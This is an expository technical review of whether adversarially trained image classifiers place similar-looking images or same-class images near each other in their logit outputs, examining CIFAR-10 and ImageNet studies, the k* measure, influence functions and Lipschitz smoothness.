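# How adversarially trained image classifiers arrange images in their outputs: visual similarity or class membership

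## Classifier outputs, adversarial training and two kinds of similarity

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". To choose the label, it computes a score for every entry on the list. Two pictures with similar scores are neighbours in the classifier's output space. Neighbours may look alike, or they may belong to the same class and look nothing alike. The training method seems to affect which kind of similarity they share. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, observed that neighbours mostly share a class in ordinary networks but look alike in networks with adversarial training, a procedure that makes classifiers harder to fool.

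### From picture to probabilities

Three datasets of labelled photographs recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten non-overlapping classes, including cat, dog, frog, airplane and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, which Krizhevsky, who helped make both datasets, groups into 20 superclasses such as "flowers" and "large carnivores". The competition version of ImageNet, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), has more than a million larger photographs, each with one of 1,000 object labels.

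To a network, a CIFAR image is a list of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, every value a whole number from 0 to 255. The layers of the network transform this list step by step into a shorter one. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, follow the usual convention and treat the activations of the second-to-last layer as the network's representation of the image, written $R(x)$. This is the penultimate representation. The last layer multiplies it by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class:

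$$z = W R(x) + b$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, one per class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, and the logit gap is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits.

The final layer of a classifier discards much of the information in the penultimate representation. In a ResNet-18, the network that Seguin and colleagues trained, this representation has 512 numbers, which the final layer reduces to ten logits on CIFAR-10. The representation can therefore change in at least 502 independent directions without changing the logits. Two images can be far apart in the penultimate layer and still have the same logits, but images with the same penultimate representation always have the same logits. Some of the best-known experiments on robust models concern the penultimate layer, so their findings carry over to the logits only in part.

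A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes, dog, cat and truck, gives a picture the logits (5, 3, 0). Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and just under 1%. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{100}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A short proof in *AutoTool* (2025) shows that two logit vectors give the same probabilities if and only if they differ by the same constant in every entry. (Some models apply a nonlinear function to their logits before softmax. In those models, adding a constant to every logit can change the predictions, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026).) Scaling the logits does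 change the probabilities, and doubling them to (10, 6, 0) raises the probability of "dog" to 98%.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it also stays the same when a constant is added to every logit. *The Z-loss* (2016) notes that the components of its gradient with respect to the logits sum to zero, which means the loss does not directly push the mean of the logits up or down.

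### Measuring who is near whom

An image's neighbours are the few other images in the collection whose logit vectors are closest to its own. Two formulas for measuring this closeness are in common use.

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors, $\lVert a - b \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$. The nearest neighbour is the image with the smallest distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

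$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction, and the nearest neighbour is the image with the largest value. Seguin and colleagues ranked images by cosine similarity between logits, while Engstrom and colleagues used Euclidean distance between penultimate-layer representations.

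The two formulas can give different nearest neighbours. For the earlier picture with logits (5, 3, 0), one candidate has logits (10, 6, 0), a more confident dog prediction with cat in second place. Another has (5, 0, 3), a dog prediction with truck in second place. Cosine similarity ranks the first candidate closer because its logits point in exactly the same direction as the picture's, while Euclidean distance ranks the second closer, at 4.2 against 5.8. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so it misses much of the difference between a confident prediction and a hesitant one.

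A less obvious weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to every logit of an image, even though the predicted probabilities stay the same. For example, the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) have a cosine of 0.2. Adding 10 to every entry of both raises it to 0.99, while subtracting each vector's mean lowers it to −1. Euclidean distance stays the same if both vectors shift by the same constant, but can change if the constants differ. Subtracting each logit vector's mean before comparing removes the problem for both measures. An experiment that skips this step may still reach the right conclusion, but its neighbour lists depend partly on a constant that has no effect on the classifier's predictions.

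The next step is to check what the neighbours look like and measure their label purity, the share that have the same label as the starting image. If four of the five nearest neighbours of a dog image are also dogs, purity is 80%.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but in such a way that the classifier gets it wrong. Ordinary training offers little protection, since it only minimises the average loss on the images as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence in the form that most later work uses:

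$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss and $S$ the set of permitted alterations. The inner part maximizes the loss over alterations $\delta$ in $S$, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small. A network trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained only on unaltered images is called a standard model.

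Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from the image plus a random alteration within the permitted limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by one fixed step in its direction, ignoring how steep the slope is.
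4. Pull any value that has strayed beyond the limit back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, and after a set number of rounds pass the altered image to training under its original label.

As a formula, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

with $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. The weights then take an ordinary training step on the altered image. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies using the gradient at the worst-case image in this way, but only for smooth functions and true maxima. Real networks satisfy neither condition, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, and their case for the method is that it works in practice.

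The limit most often quoted is 8/255 per pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so none may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range. All 3,072 values may change at once, each in its own direction. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within this limit. Seguin and colleagues took ten, which is enough to move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Other work, including that of Engstrom and colleagues, instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole alteration, which lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest barely change.

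*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong for the attacks used in a popular ranking of robust models, because even simple detectors can spot the altered images. This is a fair objection about security, but it matters less for the arrangement of images, because a person still sees the same dog in the altered image. PGD training is still used. For example, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) applies it to a classifier that steers an image generator, because the gradients of robust classifiers tend to align with human perception.

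The inner search in the min-max formula covers only slightly altered copies of one image. Two separate photographs of dogs normally differ by far more than 8 in many of their pixel values, so the objective never directly requires different pictures that look alike to have similar logits. If robust models do arrange pictures by appearance, that is a side effect that needs an explanation.

### Looking alike and sharing a label

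Visual similarity means likeness in appearance, in colour, shape, texture and layout, as people judge it or as a perceptual metric estimates it. A perceptual metric is a computed distance between images that is meant to match human judgements. Class membership is much cruder. Two images share a dataset label or they do not, whatever they look like. Everyday pictures fill all four combinations:

| | Same label | Different labels |
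|---|---|---|
| **Look alike** | Two brown dogs, both side-on on a lawn | A brown dog and a brown cat, curled up on the same sofa |
| **Look unlike** | A black Great Dane's head in close-up and a white poodle running in snow | A brown dog indoors and a white airplane against the sky |

Real datasets contain many images that look alike but belong to different classes, and many that look different but share a class. *Fine-grained Categorization* (Göring, Freytag and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difficulty of telling dog breeds apart with huskies of different breeds that look nearly the same, and Great Danes whose fur differs in colour. Class membership also depends on how a dataset is labelled. Two huskies of different breeds are both dogs in CIFAR-10 but belong to different classes in a dataset labelled by breed, so the same pair of neighbours raises label purity under the first set of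 labels and lowers it under the second.

Sharing a label is also different from being related in meaning. *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) gives the example of an orchid and a sunflower, which are close in a hierarchy of concepts but do not look much alike. In CIFAR-100 they are separate classes within one superclass, so a network that places them together is grouping them by their coarse label, not their fine labels.

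Visual similarity is harder to define than class membership. The most literal measure compares images pixel by pixel, but Brust and Denzler point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change the result considerably. Features from a trained network are less sensitive to such shifts, but they may also fail to capture differences that anyone can see, because training selected them for telling classes apart. When people judge similarity, they may consider more than appearance. *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design* (2021) mentions cyclists and traffic lights, which look nothing alike but which people may judge similar because they appear in the same places. Even appearance has more than one aspect. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses test images in which, for example, the outline of a cat is filled with elephant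 skin. Such an image resembles a cat in shape and an elephant in texture, so a description of images as "visually similar" should specify which aspect it refers to.

One shortcut is to use a network's outputs to define visual similarity. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) does roughly this. It computes cosine similarity on a compressed form of a classifier's outputs and treats the result as the visual similarity of two classes. That may be harmless for other purposes, but here it would assume the answer, because the question is whether closeness in the outputs reflects appearance.

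### Why the two are hard to separate

Gerlach (2017) remarks in *Different Measures of Structural Similarity Tap Different Aspects of Visual Object Processing* that objects of the same category are typically more similar in shape than objects of different categories, so shape can stand in for category.

If someone who had never seen the labels arranged the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images purely by looks, many of the images near a brown dog on a lawn would also be dogs, because most pictures that look like a brown dog on a lawn are pictures of brown dogs on lawns. The share would be much higher than the roughly one in ten expected if neighbours were chosen at random. If someone else sorted the same images into ten heaps by label and shuffled each heap, the brown dog's neighbours would all be dogs. On average, they would also look more like it than a random image would, since dogs look more like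 dogs than like trucks. Because both layouts produce neighbours that share a label and look alike, finding such a neighbour is no evidence for either account.

Neighbouring images are informative when they share appearance but not class, such as a brown cat beside a brown dog, or class but not appearance, such as a white poodle beside a black Great Dane. The order within a class also helps. If the layout follows appearance, the dogs nearest the starting dog should look more like it than the farther ones do, whereas a random arrangement of dogs would show no such pattern.

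A brown cat may land among the dogs only because the classifier mistakes it for a dog and gives it dog-like logits. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images, so a robust model may have more mixed neighbourhoods for this reason alone. It makes sense to check whether the cat's neighbours resemble it more closely than the average dog does, and whether the mixing remains when one counts only images that the network classifies correctly.

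Researchers who study brains and minds have faced the same problem. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations*, asked whether objects that evoke similar activity in a region of the monkey's visual cortex share a shape or a category. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, raised the concern that artificial networks might classify well by tracking shape alone. The usual remedy is to choose or make pictures in which shape and category vary independently. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, took this approach nearly as far as possible by generating pictures that look like a dog in one orientation and a boot in another, so that the category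 changes while the pixels stay the same.

This matters in practice because people use distances inside networks to measure similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes nearest-neighbour retrieval as finding images that are similar to the query or share its subject, and these two goals can call for different results. A model that returns pictures of various dogs is useless for finding altered copies of one photograph, which requires images that look like it. The same results would suit someone counting dogs in an archive, who would not want a similar-looking brown cat included.

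## Nearest neighbours in the outputs: what they look like and which labels they carry

The claim that robust models place similar-looking images together comes from one paragraph and one appendix figure. Seguin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training (robust) and without it (standard), and took seed images from five of the ten classes. For each seed, they ranked other images by the cosine similarity of their logits to the seed's and showed the five closest for one standard and one robust network. The robust network's neighbours resemble the seed in colour and object shape, and some come from other classes, while the standard network's neighbours vary in appearance but mostly share the seed's class.

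That makes 25 neighbours per network, which the authors judged by eye. They did not compute a similarity score, count labels or say how they chose the seeds. They called the result a promising lead and left a fuller analysis to later work. It interested them because they had also found, in the same paper, that the scores a robust network gives to the losing classes matter for its robustness. If those scores reflect which other things a picture resembles, that might explain why they carry so much information.

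It is easy to measure how often nearest neighbours share a class label, but most of the neighbour evidence on visual similarity still consists of researchers looking at their own figures.

### How a neighbour can come from another class

An invented example helps to see what the logits must be like for this to happen. Take four classes, in the order cat, dog, deer and airplane, and three pictures:

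| Picture | Standard logits | Robust logits |
|---|---|---|
| Brown cat | (10, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 2.5, 1, 0) |
| White cat | (10, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 0.5, 0, 1) |
| Brown dog | (1, 10, 0, 0) | (2.5, 3, 1, 0) |

Both networks classify all three pictures correctly. In the standard network, the brown cat's cosine similarity is 0.99 to the white cat and 0.20 to the brown dog. In the robust network, it is 0.79 to the white cat and 0.98 to the brown dog, so the brown cat's nearest neighbour is the dog. Subtracting each vector's mean first gives 0.99 and −0.14 in the standard network and 0.54 and 0.96 in the robust one, which leaves the brown cat's nearest neighbour in each network the same.

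A simple rule lies behind the switch. Suppose every picture has a top logit $a$, a runner-up $b$ and zeros elsewhere. Two pictures with the same top class but different runners-up have a cosine of

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2},$$

while two pictures with the same top two classes in opposite order have a cosine of

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

The picture from the other class is closer when $2ab > a^2$, or $b > a/2$, which means that the logit gap is smaller than the runner-up's lead over the remaining classes. The rule also holds for Euclidean distance and for mean-subtracted logits, because all the vectors in this simplified case have the same length and the same mean.

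Robust models do have small gaps. Seguin and colleagues found that the distribution of gaps in their robust networks on CIFAR-10 peaks at zero, and that gaps rarely exceed five. Small gaps allow images from different classes to be neighbours, but they don't determine which images end up together. The brown cat gets brown dogs as neighbours only if the runner-up class depends on what the image looks like, because a random runner-up would give it a mix of neighbours.

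### Simpler explanations for the figure

Several less interesting explanations could account for at least part of the figure.

Accuracy is the most serious of these. The robust network classified 74.0% of the unaltered test images correctly, against 94.5% for the standard network. If output neighbours shared only their predicted class, about six or seven of the robust network's 25 printed neighbours would have a different label from the seed, because on average 26% of the images it assigns to a class would belong to another. For the standard network, it would be one or two. The misclassified images may well resemble the seed too, because a cat that a network takes for a dog probably looks a bit like one. Mistakes cannot easily explain a match in colour among neighbours that the network classifies correctly. A version of the figure with only correctly classified images would have tested this,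 but Seguin and colleagues did not include one.

Flatter logits are another possible explanation, but they can explain only the mixed labels, not the matching colours. Shrinking all logits by the same factor leaves every cosine unchanged, but lowering only the largest one does not. If the standard logits in the example become (3, 1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0), the brown cat's similarity to the white cat falls to 0.90 and its similarity to the brown dog rises to 0.60, so the white cat is still closer. By the rule above, even flatter logits would eventually make the brown dog closer, but they would do the same for any dog whose second-highest logit is "cat", including white dogs.

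Seguin and colleagues used the robust network as it stood at epoch 40 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), because that version was the best teacher for their distillation experiments. This was before the learning rate was cut to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Later in training, the robust network's logit gaps on its training images grew until they resembled a standard network's, while its gaps on test images stayed small. A fully trained robust model might therefore arrange test images much as in the figure but arrange training images mostly by class. This is a guess, since the paper has no neighbour lists for later checkpoints.

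Finally, adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes its cosine similarity to other images and can even change its nearest neighbour. In the example, adding 10 to every standard logit of the two brown pictures, but not the white cat's, raises the brown cat's similarity to the brown dog to 0.89 and lowers its similarity to the white cat to 0.78. A shift that depended on colour could therefore produce visually similar neighbours without changing the predictions. Ten is huge compared with these logits, and nothing suggests that either network has a shift that large. Still, reconstruction experiments suggest that shifts common to all logits carry information about an image's brightness, and Seguin and colleagues do not report neighbours after subtracting each image's mean logit.

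None of these explanations accounts for everything in the figure, but together they are a good reason to draw only weak conclusions from its count of foreign labels, and to want numbers from more than five seeds.

### How the losing classes vary from image to image

The same paper has such numbers, though they bear on the question less directly. For every CIFAR-10 test image, the logits put the ten classes in order. Seguin and colleagues compared the orders from two networks with a statistic called average overlap:

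$$\mathrm{AO@}k = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} O(i), \qquad O(i) = \frac{|L^1_{:i} \cap L^2_{:i}|}{i}$$

Here $L^1_{:i}$ is the set of the first $i$ classes in one network's order, and $L^2_{:i}$ is the same for the other network. The paper prints $O(k)$ inside the sum, which must be a mistake. If one network ranks an image cat, dog, deer and the other ranks it cat, deer, dog, the overlaps at depths one, two and three are 1, 1/2 and 1, so the average overlap at depth three is 0.83. Early ranks count most because they enter every later term.

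Robust networks trained from different random seeds produced class orders that overlapped much more than those of a robust and a standard network. Seguin and colleagues then shuffled the images within each class, so that they compared, for example, one network's order for a frog with another network's order for a different frog. After this, robust networks overlapped less with each other than standard networks did, so a robust network's order depends more on the particular image. This variation must come largely from the image rather than from randomness in training, because separately trained robust networks produce similar orders for the same image.

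The visual-similarity account predicts this pattern. A green frog on a leaf and a brown frog on sand resemble different things, so their runner-up classes should differ. But lower accuracy also predicts part of it. If two networks are each 74% accurate, see different frogs and make independent mistakes, both will be right about 55% of the time, compared with 89% if each is 94.5% accurate. Robust networks make more mistakes, and this alone makes the top of the list less consistent after shuffling. Dropping the top class and keeping only correctly classified images would separate the two effects. Average overlap also doesn't measure appearance. It can show that the logits depend on something specific to the image, but not whether that is colour, background or how hard the image is to classify.

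On CIFAR-100, standard networks overlapped with each other more than robust networks did for the first ten ranks, and robust networks overlapped more only at later ranks. Shuffling within classes still hurt the robust networks more. Robust outputs therefore vary more within a class on both datasets, but whether robust networks agree more with each other depends on the dataset and the rank.

Seguin and colleagues also compared the networks' confidence. For each CIFAR-10 class, they ranked the test images by softmax probability and counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the maximum (500 places, with 1,000 test images per class). An average of 11.8% of images moved that far between robust and standard networks, compared with about 1.1% among robust networks. Two unrelated rankings would put 25% of images that far apart, so the disagreement between robust and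 standard networks is substantial.

The frog images on which the networks disagree suggest why. Robust networks are most confident about frogs with a prominent shape, often on a plain background. Standard networks are also confident about many cluttered frog images and less confident about some of the plain ones. All of these images are labelled "frog", so class membership cannot explain the order of confidence, but a visible property of the images seems to. This supports the idea that robust outputs follow appearance more closely. It does not establish that neighbours look alike, because two images of frogs on white backgrounds can get the same confidence but have quite different second-ranked classes.

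### Counting the labels

Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, introduced a measure for the other half of the claim. An image's $k^*$ is the rank of the nearest image with a different label when all the other images are ordered by distance from it. Dividing $k^*$ by the number of images in the class makes classes of different sizes comparable. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a normalised $k^*$ of 0.02 means that the nearest neighbour has a different label, and 0.5 means that the first image with a different label is the 25th nearest.

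Kotyan and colleagues compared three pairs of ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50, and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The distances are Euclidean and are measured in the logit layer. The tables for robust models do not name the layer, but their entries for the standard ResNet-50 match the paper's other entries for its logits and differ from those for the layer below.

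| Network | Accuracy, robust / standard | Mean $k^*$, robust / standard | Average place of first foreign label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.3% / 76.2% | 0.07 / 0.12 | 3.5 / 6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 69.2% / 81.4% | 0.11 / 0.26 | 5.5 / 13 |
| ViT-B | 72.9% / 75.5% | 0.15 / 0.26 | 7.5 / 13 |

In all three pairs, neighbours with a different class label appear earlier in the robust model. This agrees with what Seguin and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, using much larger networks and 50,000 images instead of five seeds.

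ImageNet's labels are fine-grained, with many separate dog breeds, so a neighbour with a different label may just be another breed of dog. Kotyan and colleagues also used a set of 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, where all dogs share one label. For dogs, the mean $k^*$ is 0.06 in the robust ResNet-50 and 0.14 in the standard one. With 80 images per class, this means the first non-dog is about the fifth-nearest neighbour in the robust model and the eleventh in the standard one. The robust model also has a lower $k^*$ for elephants (0.33 against 0.62) and trucks (0.24 against 0.44), while bicycles hardly change. In ViT-B, however, cars have a higher $k^*$ in the robust model (0.62 against 0.56).

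Lower accuracy is again a possible explanation, and the paper includes data to check it. Kotyan and colleagues ran the standard ResNet-50 on images with added random noise. At the noise level that cut its accuracy to 65.8%, its mean $k^*$ was 0.08, almost the same as the robust ResNet-50's 0.07 on clean images. Lower accuracy could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the standard and robust ResNet-50. It is a much worse explanation for ViT-B, where the two models differ by less than three points in accuracy but the first neighbour with a different label moves from 13th place to between seventh and eighth.

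Even the ViT-B result may not be due to adversarial training, because the networks came ready-made from different sources and the two in a pair may differ in other parts of their training. $k^*$ also varies a lot among standard networks of similar accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 reaches only 0.15 at 77.7% accuracy, while the standard ViT-B reaches 0.26 at 75.5%. The choice of distance matters little. For the standard ResNet-50, switching from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity raises the mean $k^*$ from 0.12 to 0.13.

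An image can also have a low $k^*$ when most of its neighbours share its label, because the measure stops at the first neighbour with a different label. One brown cat close to a brown dog lowers the dog's value even if the next 20 neighbours are all dogs. Two studies of the penultimate representation suggest that neighbourhoods in robust models stay mostly within a class. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) replaces the final layer of several robust models with a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours. The vote performs about as well as the original classifier on CIFAR-10, house-number photographs and a small version of ImageNet. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) compares a classifier's prediction with the majority label among the image's nearest neighbours in feature space, and finds that they still agree at a high rate after adversarial training. Both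 results would be unlikely if robust models grouped images by colour and shape regardless of class.

Among robust models, the weaker ones seem to mix classes a lot and the better ones less. Kotyan, Chen and Vargas (2024), in *Linking Robustness and Generalization*, applied the same measure to the models in RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. They call a class fractured when most of its images have a low $k^*$, which suggests that the class has broken up into small groups with other classes in between. Fracturing falls as models become both more accurate and more robust. One would expect the opposite if adversarial training mixed classes as a direct consequence of making a network robust. Fracturing also varied with the kind of limit placed on the alterations. Among CIFAR-10 models, an average of 8.55 of the ten classes were fractured with a per-pixel limit, and 5.63 with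 a limit on the total Euclidean length. This ordering is shaky, because the average skewness in the same table points the other way, although a comparison of one architecture trained under both limits agrees with the class counts.

### Influential training images

*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) appears to contradict the label counts. The researchers took two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one normally and one adversarially. They retrained the last three convolutional blocks and the final layer of each on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images without adversarial alterations. For each test image, they then identified which of those 3,200 images most influenced the prediction.

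For the network with the robust start, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases, against 55.1% for the network with the standard start. At least three of the five most influential images shared the test image's label in 77.3% of cases, against 53.8%. The influential images for the robust start also looked more like the test image. For a blue car, the top image was a similar blue car with the robust start and a red truck with the standard start. For an orange truck, it was another orange truck with the robust start and a blue and white one with the standard start. As with the CIFAR-10 neighbour figure, the authors judged the likeness by eye, here for one randomly selected test image per class.

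Here the robustly pretrained network has both more label agreement and more visual similarity. This conflicts with the $k^*$ results less than it seems to, mainly because influence and distance are different quantities.

An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more during training. The standard formula is

$$I(x, x') = -\nabla_\theta L(x')^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x),$$

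where $x$ is the training image, $x'$ the test image, $\nabla_\theta L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that the training image helps. Computing influence this way avoids retraining the network once for every training image.

The labels enter through the gradients. To see how, ignore $H$ and look only at the weights of the final layer. The gradient for one image is then the product of its error vector $p - y$ (predicted probabilities minus the correct answer) and its penultimate representation $R(x)$. A small training step on $x$ lowers the loss on $x'$ in proportion to

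$$\big[(p - y) \cdot (p' - y')\big] \, \big[R(x) \cdot R(x')\big].$$

In a ResNet the penultimate activations are never negative, so the second factor cannot be negative and the sign depends on the error vectors.

In the invented robust logits, the product of the error vectors is +0.12 for the brown cat and the white cat, and −0.29 for the brown cat and the brown dog. Training on the white cat helps the network recognise the brown cat, but training on the brown dog hurts, because it pushes a very similar picture towards "dog". The brown dog is therefore a harmful training example for the brown cat, even though it is the brown cat's nearest neighbour in the outputs. A ranking by helpful influence tends to exclude the cross-class look-alikes that a ranking by output distance includes. The full calculation also includes $H$ and earlier layers, so this argument explains the tendency but not the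 exact percentages.

The networks also differ. Both were retrained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, so neither is a robust model in the usual sense, although one inherits its early layers from a robust model. That network was about five points more accurate on CIFAR-10, whereas the standard network was more accurate in the comparisons by Seguin and colleagues and by Kotyan and colleagues. In all three studies, the more accurate network has more label agreement. Utrera and colleagues argue that a five-point difference in accuracy cannot by itself explain a gap of more than 20 points in label matches. That seems right, and the ViT-B pair likewise differs more in $k^*$ than its accuracy would suggest. Even so, accuracy explains the direction of the label results more simply than any general effect of adversarial training on class membership would.

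The figures from Seguin and colleagues and from Utrera and colleagues both show closer matches in colour and shape with adversarial training, even though their label results differ. In the influence study, the closer visual match appeared along with more label agreement, so it is less likely to be just a by-product of mixed labels.

### Other neighbour studies

No direct follow-up to the CIFAR-10 figure seems to exist, but several other papers have looked at neighbours in robust networks. *THAT* (2021), which came out a few months before the work of Seguin and colleagues, uses features from a robust encoder to retrieve the five nearest ImageNet training images for a query that an attacker has altered. The retrieved images look like the query both when the method succeeds and when it fails. The failures are more interesting, because one would expect wrong answers with similar-looking neighbours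 if appearance shaped the features. The similarity is again judged by eye, and the neighbours are found using features rather than logits. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that a robust image encoder keeps returning neighbours with the right content when someone attacks the query, while two other similarity metrics do not.

The strongest evidence against a special role for adversarial training comes from Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*. To correct the mistakes of a standard ResNet-50, they took 1,031 images it had misclassified and searched about 950,000 Flickr photographs for similar ones, measuring similarity by Euclidean distance between penultimate representations. They added the matches to the training data, retrained the classifier and tested it again on the original mistakes.

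The retrained classifier got 32.4% of these images right with neighbours from a standard ResNet-50, 33.1% with neighbours from a robust ResNet-50, and 16.8% with random pictures from the same classes. On a separate set of mistakes not used in the search, its accuracy was 28.1% with the standard features and 26.8% with the robust ones. Singla and colleagues concluded that adversarial robustness is not critical for finding similar images.

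This is a test with a numerical outcome, which most of the other neighbour studies lack, but it addresses a narrower question. The search for each image covered only photographs found under its own class name, so a brown dog could never come up as a neighbour of a brown cat. Robust and standard features may well be equally good at finding similar cats among photographs of cats and still differ in how close they place dogs to cats. The outcome measured was also classification accuracy, which depends on more than how similar the pictures look.

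The best features in that study came from DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, which scored 36.3% on the original mistakes. When Singla and colleagues used DINO to search the whole pool regardless of class name, it often returned pictures that looked similar but lacked the right object, such as scenes with no king snake when the query was a king snake. Look-alike neighbours from other classes can therefore arise without adversarial training. Their presence in robust models might partly reflect a weaker influence of labels on the outputs, rather than a specific tendency to group images by appearance.

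Singla and colleagues also compared neighbours on a dataset that labels each image with both its object and its setting, such as snow, night or indoors. Among an image's 25 nearest neighbours, the object matched far more often than the setting. The setting is a large part of how an image looks, so features that are good at finding similar pictures may still capture some aspects of appearance much better than others.

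Recent work has begun to use models instead of people to judge neighbours. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) proposes a new retrieval method and uses two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to compare its neighbours with those found by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. The networks it tests are not adversarially trained, but the same procedure could score thousands of neighbour lists from robust and standard models. The result depends on the judge, however. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, GPT-4o chose the new method's neighbours in 78.5% of cases and Gemini in 91.5%. The paper also counts a matching object and a matching background together as signs of a good neighbour, and a study of robust models would have to score them separately.

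## What adversarial training should do to the outputs: theory and measured geometry

Seguin and colleagues gave one reason for their neighbour figure: they found it intuitive that adversarial training would make a network favour visual similarity. The argument is easy to fill in. Adversarial training keeps a network's outputs from changing much when the pixels change a little. Pictures that look alike differ only a little, so they should get similar outputs and become neighbours. Stated mathematically, this argument proves much less than it seems to.

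### A bound that runs one way

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, define the relevant kind of smoothness. A network's outputs $f$ are locally Lipschitz around an image $x$, with constant $L$ and radius $r$, if for every class $i$

$$|f_i(x) - f_i(x')| \le L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{whenever } \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \le r.$$

For the per-pixel limit, the distance between two images is the largest difference between matching pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit of 8/255 is a distance of about 0.031. Of the training methods Yang and colleagues compared, adversarial training and two related methods gave the smoothest outputs in this sense.

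The inequality guarantees that close images get close outputs, so images with very different outputs cannot be too close together. The neighbour figure shows the converse, that images with close outputs look alike, which the inequality does not guarantee. For example, a network that gives every image the same logits satisfies the inequality with $L = 0$, but it makes every image a neighbour of every other, whether or not they look alike.

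The converse would need a lower bound, something like

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \ge m \cdot d_{\text{visual}}(x, x')$$

with $m$ above zero and $d_{\text{visual}}$ a measure of how different two pictures look. No network can satisfy this for all possible images. A theorem of topology, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, implies that any continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to ten logits gives identical logits to some image and its photographic negative. Such a pair may be meaningless coloured noise, so the bound could still hold roughly for photographs. But that would be an empirical fact about photographs and trained networks, and smoothness alone does not imply it.

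### How far apart photographs are

Look-alikes also differ by more than a little in the distance that adversarial training uses. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, or 54 colour levels, almost seven times the training limit of eight levels. Even if an attacker moves both images towards each other by the full limit, 38 levels remain between them. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, the minimum distance between two classes ranges from 0.211 to 0.412 across pairs of classes and averages 0.309. Within a class, distances reach 1.0, the largest value possible.

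This distance is a poor guide to looks, because it depends entirely on the single pixel value that differs most. Two copies of a photograph are at the maximum distance if one has a white speck where the other is black. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, giving each CIFAR-10 test image the label of its nearest training image under this distance fails about 82% of the time, while random guessing would fail 90% of the time. (The table heads this column "accuracy", but the text treats the figures as error rates, which makes much more sense.)

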